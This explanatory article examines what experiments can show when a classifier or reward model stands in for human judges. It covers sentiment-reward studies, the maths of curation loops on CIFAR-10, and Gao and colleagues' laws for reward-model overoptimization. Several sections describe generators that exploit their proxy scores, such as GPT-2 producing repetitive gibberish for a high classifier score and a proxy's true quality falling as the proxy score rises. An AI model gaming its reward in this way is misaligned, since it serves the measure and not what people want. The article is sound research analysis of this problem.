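# What experiments can and cannot show when a classifier plays the human user

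## What does it mean for a classifier to play the user?

Developers train many generative models, which produce text or images, on human preferences. A person compares two or more outputs and picks the best one, and a training procedure then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like it. This is one of the main ways human wishes enter a model, so it matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. But human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so many experiments use another model's answers instead. This other model is called a simulated user, and the experiment treats its outputs as a person's true preferences. How much the experiment can show about people depends on what the simulated user has in common with them.

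*dFlowGRPO* (2026), for example, presents a training method for discrete flow models, a family of text generators, and tests it on film reviews from IMDb. The generator receives the phrase "Positive movie review:" or "Negative movie review:" with the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real review, and writes the next 32. A sentiment classifier, a model that estimates how probable it is that a text is positive or negative, scores the new tokens. The reward is the probability of the requested sentiment plus the share of distinct words, which penalizes repetition. Training raised this reward from 1.5214 to 1.9870, out of a possible 2, and the success rate from 0.6007 to 0.9915. The paper thus uses the same reward to train the generator and to show that the training worked. The reward doesn't measure whether a reader would take the 32 tokens for a positive review, or for a review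 at all.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of this experiment and then had people do the judging, which is rarer. They trained a classifier on Amazon product reviews and used it to judge how the language model GPT-2 continued passages from books. The score was the log odds that the text is positive, so 0 means an even chance and +8 means 99.97 percent. Their simulated "human" always chose the continuation with the higher score. With 20,000 to 60,000 such choices, they could train GPT-2 nearly as well as by giving it the classifier's scores directly. When they removed the term that kept GPT-2 close to ordinary language, the average score reached about +8 and the text became incoherent. One continuation begins "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

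With that term in place, the generator wrote readable prose. The researchers then trained a second generator on 5,000 human choices, in each of which a labeler picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. When labelers compared the two generators on 1,024 excerpts, they preferred the one trained on human choices 77 percent of the time. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because the same labeling company, Scale AI, supplied both the training choices and the comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues themselves call this kind of evaluation perilous. Even so, the gap is wide for a task as simple as writing cheerful text.

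Four years later, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used a sentiment classifier to compare training algorithms in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, trains a generator directly on pairs of outputs in which the better one is marked. The established alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a reinforcement learning algorithm usually run with a separately trained reward model. The classifier labelled the preferred output in each pair of IMDb continuations and supplied the scores for the final comparison. DPO performed better, even than a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. Later papers have reused the test. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) compares new algorithms with DPO on it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) repeats the set-up, including the generator,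 GPT-2-large, and uses SiEBERT as the classifier. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) also uses SiEBERT, to score 2,048 IMDb test inputs.

### From scores to choices

A reward model gives an output a score. Its makers usually train it to predict which of two outputs a person prefers, and for that they need an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The Luce rule assumes that a person picks option $k$ out of $K$ with probability

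$$P(k) = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}},$$

where $r_k$ is the score of option $k$. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the person picks the first option 73 percent of the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability. To train a reward model, researchers collect people's choices and adjust the scores until the formula makes those choices as probable as possible.

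The formula requires a choice of scale for the classifier's score. Ziegler and colleagues used log odds, while *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* reports the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose two texts have log odds of +3 and −3. A user who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the positive text 99.8 percent of the time on the log-odds scale and 86 percent of the time on the bounded scale. With the same classifier and texts, the user on the bounded scale therefore picks the lower-scoring text more than fifty times as often. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses a bounded scale, adds random noise that makes choices follow the Luce rule, and lets the user reject both texts. The simulated users in the two older sentiment experiments make no random choices. So saying that "a classifier played the user" leaves many details unspecified,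 including how much label noise, meaning random error in the recorded preferences, the experiment contains.

Two more tools come up constantly. Best-of-n sampling means drawing $n$ outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. If one output in ten is a rave review, and raves score highest, the best of 16 is a rave 81 percent of the time. KL divergence measures how far a generator's output distribution $\pi$ has moved from its starting distribution $\rho$:

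$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right].$$

If a generator goes from writing positive reviews half the time to writing them nine times in ten, and does not change otherwise, its divergence from the original is 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Training methods commonly maximize the average score minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to its start. Removing this term produced the gibberish above.

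Best-of-n also moves the distribution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes the distance as $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which is 1.84 nats for $n = 16$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper limit. For example, a generator with two equally likely outputs can move at most 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

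### Three jobs for a simulated user

A simulated user can select training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies curation loops, in which developers repeatedly retrain a generator on the outputs of its own that a user chose. In the paper's image experiments, a classifier chooses the outputs. The rejected outputs are discarded, and the generator never receives a score.

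The classifier can also label pairs of outputs, as in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues. The training data then include both outputs and record which one the classifier preferred. *dFlowGRPO* uses the classifier's score itself as a reward, which is similar to labeling but conveys more information with each answer.

The classifier can also score the final result. As in the other two jobs, it takes in a text and returns a number. But Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that models for training and models for evaluation should not replace each other even though they perform the same task. His reason is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When one classifier both labels the pairs and scores the outcome, a high score shows that the algorithm is good at raising that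 classifier's output. Rafailov and colleagues say openly that they use the sentiment task to find out how efficiently each algorithm optimizes a known reward, which is a fair question.

Some experiments use one model to play the user and another to evaluate the results. In the sentiment task of *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), a large language model judges the pairs in place of humans, and a separate sentiment classifier evaluates the resulting texts. This is a harder test because a gain has to show up on a model that didn't supply the judgments. It is less independent than it looks, though, because different models can make the same errors. Gehrmann had several language models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same answer 89 percent of the time, while human raters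 agreed with each other 73 percent of the time on the same material. He concludes that the two models look for similar features in the text.

### Why researchers accept the substitution

The most obvious reason to use a model in place of people is price. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator in which prompted language models play the annotators. They put the cost of 1,000 labels at $6, a fiftieth of what people would charge. Some questions can't practically be studied with human annotators at all. Gao and colleagues needed many measurements of small effects, and in one experiment they used best-of-n sampling with $n$ up to 60,000.

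Human judgments are also hard to reproduce. In the four-way sentiment task of Ziegler and colleagues, two labelers picked the same continuation 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random picking, and even the researchers agreed with each other only 62 percent of the time. In an earlier version of the task, labelers rated texts from 1 to 10, and their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the generator's changing output. A frozen classifier always gives the same text the same score. This let the team show the spread over five training runs for the simulated user, but their chart of human results has no error bars because they had no estimate of how much training runs vary.

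The third advantage is that researchers can query the true score as often as they like. Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs and measured the generator's average score and KL divergence after every 100 steps. They could plot this curve only because the classifier's score was the true score by definition. For summaries and dialogue, they had to ask GPT-4 which of two texts was better. Knowing the score function $r$ also lets researchers work out the best generator for a given penalty $\beta$, which produces each text with probability proportional to $\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Ziegler and colleagues could therefore estimate how far their training fell short of the best possible result. Researchers can't apply this formula to human judges because they don't know $r$.

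### Three kinds of validity

An experiment has internal validity if the cause that the researchers name really produced the result within the experiment. DPO beat PPO on the IMDb task, but poor tuning of PPO could produce the same result. Rafailov and colleagues guarded against that by trying a range of settings and two implementations of PPO with access to the true scores, one of them with extra tuning. The simulated user also helps because, unlike a human labeler, it can't become less careful partway through one of the runs.

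External validity is whether the result holds for the people and settings it is meant to describe. There is some evidence of this for DPO. Human raters who compared summaries of Reddit posts chose DPO's over PPO's 58 percent of the time. The direction of the result therefore carried over to a different task, but the raters did not judge film reviews, so there is no human measure of the size of DPO's lead on IMDb.

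A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after, which here is human preference. The sentiment case is weakest on this point. Ziegler and colleagues told their labelers to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative even if its attitude was positive. A classifier trained on product reviews gets no such instructions. The researchers also didn't expect it to recognize whether text made sense, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. The simulated user therefore leaves out part of what a reader wants. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* shows the same problem in a small way, since its evaluation sends even empty strings to the classifier, which returns a sentiment score for them.

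Human judges do not guarantee construct validity either. In the summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one for 96 percent of Reddit posts, but the model was copying whole sentences from the source. Copying is quick to check, and the researchers suspect that some labelers checked for little else. Comparing a simulated user with human judges therefore tests it against what people chose under particular instructions and time pressure, which may differ from what they care about.

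### Five kinds of claim

Papers that use simulated users draw five kinds of conclusions, which vary widely in strength. Each kind requires more of the simulated user than the one before.

1. Theorems that hold for any score function. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if a user picks among $K$ outputs by the Luce rule, and the generator retrains on the picks alone, then the expected value of $e^{r}$ rises from round to round towards its maximum. The score $r$ can reward beauty or correct spelling; the proof needs it to have an upper limit and to stay the same, and it idealizes the generator as able to learn any distribution. No classifier has to resemble anyone. The word "human" in the paper's title rests entirely on the assumption that people choose in this way from one fixed score.

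2. Qualitative patterns. An example is overoptimization, the stage at which the score that a generator trains on keeps rising while the true score falls. Gao and colleagues find it when a large reward model, the gold model, defines the truth and a proxy model, trained on the gold model's labels, guides the generator. For people to show the same rise and fall, their judgments have to depart from the proxy's in roughly the way the gold model's do, so the content of the score now matters. Agreement on individual pairs is not enough. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 with a single prompt matched human choices about as often as people matched each other, 65 against 66 percent, and still gave a qualitatively different picture of overoptimization, because it lacked the variability of human annotators.

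3. Rankings of methods, such as "DPO beats PPO". A broad pattern can survive a simulated user with a crude bias. A ranking may not, because the bias can favor one of the competitors. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries with PPO's under two prompts. When the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, DPO won 47 percent of the comparisons; when it also asked about conciseness, DPO won 54 percent, and with human raters 58. GPT-4 favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, and one added criterion was enough to move DPO from just behind to just ahead. With 272 respondents in the human comparison, 47 percent is not clearly different from a tie, but a published ranking often rests on gaps of that size. Dubois and colleagues make rankings their explicit target: they count their simulator as a success if it orders methods as people would,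 whatever it gets wrong about single outputs.

4. Numerical laws. Gao and colleagues fit formulas that predict the gold score from the KL divergence, and checked one of them at $n = 60{,}000$ after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$. A ranking by win rate needs the simulated user to get better and worse right. A law needs the distances as well. Going from +3 to +8 in log odds is a gain of five units, but in probability it is a step from 95.3 to 99.97 percent. Both scales put every pair of texts in the same order, and a curve fitted to one will have different coefficients, perhaps a different shape, from a curve fitted to the other. For the law to describe people, one of these scales would have to be theirs, and comparisons that always go to the higher score carry no information about which.

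5. Statements about people. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that more curated synthetic data on the Web "automatically optimizes preferences" for future models. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) speaks of a majority group that values only brevity and a minority that also values positive sentiment; the minority is a formula with 70 percent of the weight on a sentiment classifier's score and 30 percent on conciseness. In claims like these the user has stopped being an instrument and become the subject. Someone has to know who does the choosing, what they can see when they choose, and whether they will want the same thing next year. A fixed classifier can reveal output drift, a change over time in what the generator produces, but it cannot reveal preference drift, a change in what the user wants, because the experimenters have ruled that out in advance. As for who chooses, Ferbach and colleagues themselves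 pass on a warning from the makers of one dataset of rated synthetic images: the people who did the rating were mostly Western, educated and comparatively rich.

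## What happens to an image generator when a classifier picks its training data?

People who use Midjourney, a commercial image generator, type a prompt and get four pictures. They can then "upscale" the one they like, or request it at a higher resolution. JourneyDB, a dataset for training image models, contains only the upscaled pictures, so a generator trained on it learns from what earlier users chose. The curation loop of Ferbach and colleagues repeats this over many generations of models. In their experiments on photographs, the score comes from VGG11, an image-recognition network, instead of a user.

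### One round by hand

Each round of the curation loop has three steps.

1. The generator produces $K$ candidate images, drawn independently from its current distribution $p_t$.
2. The user picks one of them by the Luce rule, so image $x$ wins with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$.
3. After many such picks, the developers retrain the generator on the picked images alone.

The theory assumes that the retrained generator reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly. The new distribution is then the old one times a multiplier:

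$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,w(x)}{w(x) + w(x_2) + \dots + w(x_K)}\right].$$

Here $w(x)$ is short for $e^{r(x)}$, and the average is over the other $K-1$ candidates, $x_2$ to $x_K$. The multiplier is larger for images with higher scores, but it is always below $K$. With two candidates, for example, no image can become more than twice as common in one round.

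Suppose that one image in ten is an airplane, and that the user scores every airplane 5 points above every other image. With $K=2$, both candidates are airplanes 1 percent of the time, and the pick is then certain to be an airplane. In 18 percent of pairs exactly one candidate is an airplane, and the user picks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-5}) = 0.993$. The share of airplanes after one round is therefore

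$$0.01 + 0.18 \times 0.993 = 0.189.$$

When $K$ is very large, the other candidates are a nearly perfect sample of the generator's output, and the update becomes simpler:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_t}\left[e^{r(z)}\right]}.$$

In the example, the share of airplanes goes from 10 percent to $0.1e^5/(0.1e^5+0.9)$, or 94 percent, in a single round. A milder user, who scores airplanes only half a point higher, picks the airplane from a mixed pair 62 percent of the time. With $K=2$ this moves the share from 10 to 12 percent. The same calculation for other values of $K$, repeated until airplanes pass 90 percent, gives these figures:

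| Candidates per choice | Gap of 5: share after one round | Gap of 5: rounds to pass 90% | Gap of 0.5: share after one round | Gap of 0.5: rounds to pass 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.9% | 5 | 12.2% | 18 |
| 4 | 33.8% | 3 | 13.7% | 12 |
| 20 | 82.1% | 2 | 15.1% | 10 |
| Very many | 94.3% | 1 | 15.5% | 9 |

All eight users end up with a generator that makes almost nothing but airplanes. Some get there in one round and others take eighteen.

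### Where the loop ends

The main result of Ferbach and colleagues covers every row of this table at once. Let $r_*$ be the highest score that the original generator can reach. Then in each round

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\left[e^{r}\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

In the airplane example with $K=2$ and scores of 5 and 0, the average of $e^r$ starts at 15.7. After one round, the formula gives a lower bound of 22.3, and the actual value is 28.8.

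The last term contains the variance of $e^r$, which measures how much the generator's outputs differ in score. As long as they differ, the average rises. But the average can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, so its increases, and therefore the variance, must shrink to zero. In the end, practically all of the output has the top score. The generator stops changing only when every output has the same score, so a user with no preferences leaves it as it was.

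This variance measures only differences in score, and images with the same score can still look very different. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the original generator produces top-scoring images with positive probability, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those images, so their relative frequencies don't change. If every airplane got the same score, the generator would end up with its full original variety of airplanes.

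In one toy experiment, the data are points in eight clusters. The score is constant within a radius of 1 from the center of one cluster, to let the generator keep a whole region of points, and falls with distance beyond that. The generator ended up producing points only from that cluster.

VGG11's scores have no such flat top, because the network's probability for "airplane" can come very close to 1 without reaching it. The positive-probability condition therefore probably fails for real classifiers. The average of $e^r$ still rises to its limit, but selection keeps favoring some airplanes over others. With the score used in the experiment below and very large $K$, the frequency of an airplane that VGG11 rates at 0.999, relative to one rated at 0.95, grows by a factor of about 12 over ten rounds.

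For large $K$, repeatedly picking favorites also optimizes the same objective as ordinary preference training. After $t$ rounds, $p_t(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, which maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $p_0$, with $\beta = 1/t$. The penalty therefore weakens with each round. Ten rounds have the same effect as one optimization with $\beta = 0.1$, even though the developers never see a score or a rejected image.

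### The airplane run

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. Ferbach and colleagues first trained a flow model, which turns random noise into images step by step, on the 50,000 photographs in the training set. In every round, the model generates 50,000 images and a simulated user selects 2,500 of them. The simulated user is a VGG11 network that classifies 92.39 percent of CIFAR-10's test photographs correctly. It gives each image $x$ the score $r(x) = 5\,q_0(x)$, where $q_0(x)$ is the network's probability that $x$ shows an airplane. The researchers chose the airplane class arbitrarily.

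Over ten rounds the average score rose steadily and the output narrowed to airplanes. Individual images did not degrade, unlike the text GPT-2 wrote without its KL term. Precision, which estimates the share of generated images that look like real ones, went up. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from real ones, got much worse. The researchers attributed this mainly to the missing classes, since the distance levelled off when the share of airplanes reached its maximum.

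Both the preprint and the published version of the paper report keeping 2,500 of 50,000 images per round. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), which repeats the set-up with several target classes, gives the same figure. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) reports keeping 25,000 of 50,000, but in a different experiment, on malicious selection. That experiment uses a different type of generator, and its classifier is a VGG11 network with 92.79 percent accuracy. Each image scores 10 minus its class number, so the honest user likes airplanes (class 0) best, then automobiles, then birds, and so on down to trucks.

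The difference affects the value of $K$ we can infer. Ferbach and colleagues describe the selection on CIFAR-10 as $K$-way comparisons but give no value for $K$ there. If each image is compared only once, keeping 2,500 out of 50,000 implies $K=20$, and keeping 25,000 implies $K=2$. Their toy experiments fit this assumption, since they compare pairs and keep 5,000 of 10,000 points. But the selection could also reuse images or leave some out, so $K=20$ is an inference.

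With $K=20$ and a gap of 5, the table gives 82 percent airplanes after one round and more than 99 percent after two. In the actual run, the share reached its maximum only towards the end of the ten rounds. One likely reason is that the researchers continued training the existing network (fine-tuning) on a million images per round instead of retraining it from scratch. If these images all come from the 2,500 picks, the network trains on each pick 400 times, and it may still not fully match their distribution. Another possible reason is that many generated images are ambiguous, so the real gaps are smaller than 5.

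Wei and Zhang report a consistent result. After one round with their honest user, the average score was 6.36, while a perfect learner that started with equal class shares and used pairwise choices would have reached about 7.0. The speed in the table is therefore better read as an upper limit for real generators. Their generator also drifted towards airplanes over further rounds, so the direction of the drift has held up with a second generator and a second scoring rule.

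### When the user prefers whatever the classifier recognizes easily

We would expect a generator to make airplanes for a user who likes airplanes. The second CIFAR-10 experiment is more interesting because its score, $r(x) = 15 \max_i q_i(x)$, doesn't single out any class. Here $q_i(x)$ is VGG11's probability for class $i$, so an image scores well if the network is confident about it, whether it shows a frog or a truck. Over 20 rounds, the average confidence rose by a few hundredths, and the class shares moved further and further apart. Ferbach and colleagues explain that the network's confidence differs from class to class, so the score still favors some classes even though its formula treats them all alike.

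The large-$K$ update shows how this works. Adding it up over all images of a class $c$ gives

$$P_{t+1}(c) = P_t(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r} \mid c\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}.$$

A class's share of the output grows if its average $e^r$ is above the overall average. Small differences are enough because the factor of 15 enlarges them and the loop compounds them. Suppose two classes each start with half of the output, and VGG11's confidence is 0.95 on every image of the first and 0.90 on every image of the second. The first class makes up 68 percent of the output after one round and 98 percent after five.

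The researchers repeated the experiment three times and got nearly the same curves, so the drift is systematic and not just sampling noise. With only 2,500 picks per round, a class share of 10 percent has a random error of about 0.6 percentage points, and these errors accumulate because each generator is trained on the last one's output. But noise would raise the shares of different classes in different runs.

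The repetitions do not show that another classifier would favor the same classes. The theorem predicts only that the average of $e^r$ will rise, for any fixed score. Which classes win depends on how confident this VGG11 network is on the images that this generator makes. The order can also change during a run, so the class that leads after one round may not win in the end. Suppose again that two classes, trucks and cats, start with equal shares. VGG11 has a confidence of 0.95 on every truck, nearly 1.00 on one cat in five, and 0.80 on the other cats. Trucks have the higher average confidence, and with very large $K$ their share rises from 50 to 66 percent in the first round. But the cats with confidence near 1.00 score highest, so the trucks' share falls to 52 percent in the second round, 35 in the third and 11 in the fifth.

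Ferbach and colleagues write that the result may imply that biases emerge or grow in a "filtered internet". The general mechanism supports this, because if people's choices correlate even weakly with some feature of an image, and nothing counteracts the selection, repeated selection will amplify that feature. The experiment doesn't show which features those are for people. People don't choose pictures by how sure a network is that they show one of ten objects, and an image that is hard to classify may be what someone wanted.

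### Adding real photographs

Developers can also keep real data in the training set. In the paper's version of this, a number $\lambda$ sets the mixture:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \lambda\,p_t(x)\,H(x)}{1+\lambda},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the real data, or of the original generator. With $\lambda = 1/2$, two thirds of the training data are reference images and one third are the user's picks.

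Ferbach and colleagues prove two things about this loop when it starts from the reference distribution. The average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value in all later rounds, provided that the starting images differ in score. And if $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, the generator stays within a fixed distance of the reference:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \leq -\log\bigl(1-\lambda(K-1)\bigr).$$

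The condition holds exactly when the picks make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. If users choose among four pictures, as on Midjourney, the picks must make up less than a quarter.

The researchers repeated the confidence experiment on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 1/2$. The ten classes kept roughly equal shares, and the average confidence rose and then levelled off. If $K=2$, the distance bound covers this run. The limit is then 0.69 nats, and no image can become more than twice as common as it is in the reference data. If $K=20$, as the number of kept images suggests, the bound requires $\lambda$ below 1/19, so it doesn't apply.

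The reference images still explain most of the stability, because they make up two thirds of the training data. CIFAR-10 has equally many photographs of each class, so the reference images alone give every class two thirds of 10 percent, or 6.7 percent of the training data. If all the picks came from one class, its share would be 40 percent, the maximum. These limits hold for any user and any $K$, as long as the generator learns the mixture correctly. For the airplane lover with a gap of 5, the share of airplanes would settle at 17 percent with $K=2$ and close to 40 percent with very large $K$. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the real data contains and on how much of it there is, which an experimenter can set through $\lambda$ but nobody sets for the Web.

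### From VGG11 to people

If people do choose by the Luce rule from one fixed score, the end state can be predicted without further measurement. How fast the loop gets there depends on $K$, on the gaps between scores and on how completely the generator learns. Midjourney sets $K$ to four. The researchers chose the factors that set the gaps, 5 and 15, rather than measuring them in people. A gap of 5 means that someone picks the airplane from a mixed pair 993 times out of 1,000. With four candidates, reducing the gap to 0.5 raises the number of rounds needed to pass 90 percent from 3 to 12. If each round is a new generation of commercial models, the loop could take a few decades instead of a few years, and it is harder to believe that the score would stay fixed for that long.

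The simulated user also faces a different choice from a Midjourney user. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the simulated user may have to choose between an airplane and a frog, while a Midjourney user who asks for a butterfly gets four butterflies. Choosing among them can affect which colors or styles of butterfly become common, but the share of butterflies in the dataset depends mostly on how many people ask for them. The theorem could apply to each prompt separately, but the collapse to a single class has no direct counterpart on a site where users name the subject first.

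The loop also discards everything except the latest picks, whereas old pictures usually stay online. Ferbach and colleagues expect that training on accumulated data would make the loop more stable and keep the variance of the scores from collapsing, but they leave the proof to later work. They also study only one generator. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* analyzes several models that train on each other's outputs, and finds that in that setting, curating one model's data can weaken its long-term alignment or reverse the intended effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed score with user preferences that change with the model's output.

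Ferbach and colleagues are more careful about scope than their title suggests. They describe their work as mostly theoretical and their experiments as illustrative. In the abstract, they conclude that curation amplifies biases "of the reward model", which accurately describes the CIFAR-10 results. They write in their discussion of broader impacts that the effect of curation "heavily depends on the agent performing the curation and its underlying reward function". They also sketch how to extend the update to a mixture of scores, but point out that their convergence proof doesn't carry over because different scores can have different top images. They name as an open question how the choice of score, such as confidence, quality or diversity, affects the resulting bias.

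## How does a gold-versus-proxy experiment measure overoptimization?

In the curation loop, the simulated user's picks go straight into the training data. Developers of language models usually train a reward model on people's choices instead, and then optimize the generator against its scores, which can be wrong. Gao and colleagues measured the damage from those errors by using a gold model in place of the people. Their 2022 paper introduced the gold-versus-proxy design that many later experiments use.

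### The set-up

The gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The experiment has five steps.

1. A generator, in most runs with 1.2 billion parameters, writes pairs of answers to the same instruction.
2. The gold model scores both answers, and the researchers record the higher-scoring one as preferred. They collect 100,000 of these comparisons and hold out 10 percent for testing.
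3. Proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learn to predict the preferences in the other 90,000.
4. The researchers optimize the generator against one proxy, either with best-of-n sampling or with PPO.
5. The gold model scores the outputs.

The labels are deterministic, unlike those in the Bradley-Terry model, even when two scores are nearly equal. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random and got noisier results. They shifted all scores so that the original generator averages 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the original generator's average.

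One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The generator's first answer was a confused one about mussels. Among the first 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the pothole as a better answer than the sponge, because its gold score is higher. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

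### The two laws

On average, the gold score first rises and then falls as the generator moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues describe the curves with $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized generator and the original one. For best-of-n sampling they found

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

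The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method, so each formula has its own pair. A larger $\alpha$ makes the early rise steeper, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decline start earlier.

The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the derivative of $d \log d$ is $\log d + 1$, which gives

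$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Putting these values back into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the peak | $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score back at 0 | $d = \alpha/\beta$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |
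| KL divergence there, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

The paper labels a chart of maximum best-of-n scores with $\alpha/(2\beta)$, but that is the location of the maximum, not its height.

Suppose that a proxy has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ under best-of-n sampling. The gold score then peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The whole gain is lost at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n can therefore pass its peak, but going far beyond it takes too many samples to be practical. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. Without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

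The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails there. They tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which removes the problem, but the new formula was much worse at predicting later parts of the curve. They chose both laws because they fit the data, without deriving them from a theory.

### Why the run with 60,000 samples counts as a prediction

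A formula chosen after looking at the data will usually fit that data. For best-of-n, the researchers settled on the formula when they had results only up to $n = 1{,}000$. The KL divergence there is

$$\log 1000 - \tfrac{999}{1000} = 6.91 - 1.00 = 5.91 \text{ nats}.$$

They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the same calculation gives $11.00 - 1.00 = 10.0$ nats. The new measurements could have contradicted the formula, but they agreed with it well. This is stronger evidence than fitting a curve to half of the data and checking it on the rest, because researchers who have already seen the other half may have picked a formula that suits it. The reinforcement learning formula has only this weaker kind of evidence.

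Using sixty times as many samples increases $d$ by only 30 percent, from 2.43 to 3.16. The test therefore supports the formula somewhat beyond the original range, with the same gold model and the same kind of prompts.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies are safer to optimize against. With the generator and data held constant, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted all the proxies, while $\beta$ fell as they grew. The researchers could therefore predict the highest gold score for a proxy of a given size.

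More data also helped, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Repetition didn't make up for missing data. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. A proxy trained once on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686, and training on the same comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684 and did not improve gold scores after optimization. With 8,000 different comparisons, the loss was 0.655. Larger proxies needed nearly as much data as small ones to do noticeably better than chance. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so Gao and colleagues warn that it may be a quirk of their set-up.

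"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared only two sizes of generator, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger generator does not seem to have exploited the proxy's mistakes faster.

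The result for the KL penalty is more surprising, because GPT-2 wrote gibberish without one in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment. In the gold-model experiment, a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably change the gold score. It also made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. The two results are compatible, since a generator whose training stops early doesn't get as far as writing gibberish. Gao and colleagues add that their finding could depend heavily on the training settings, and they used no penalty in their other reinforcement learning runs.

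KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning took far more of it than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. In a plot of gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

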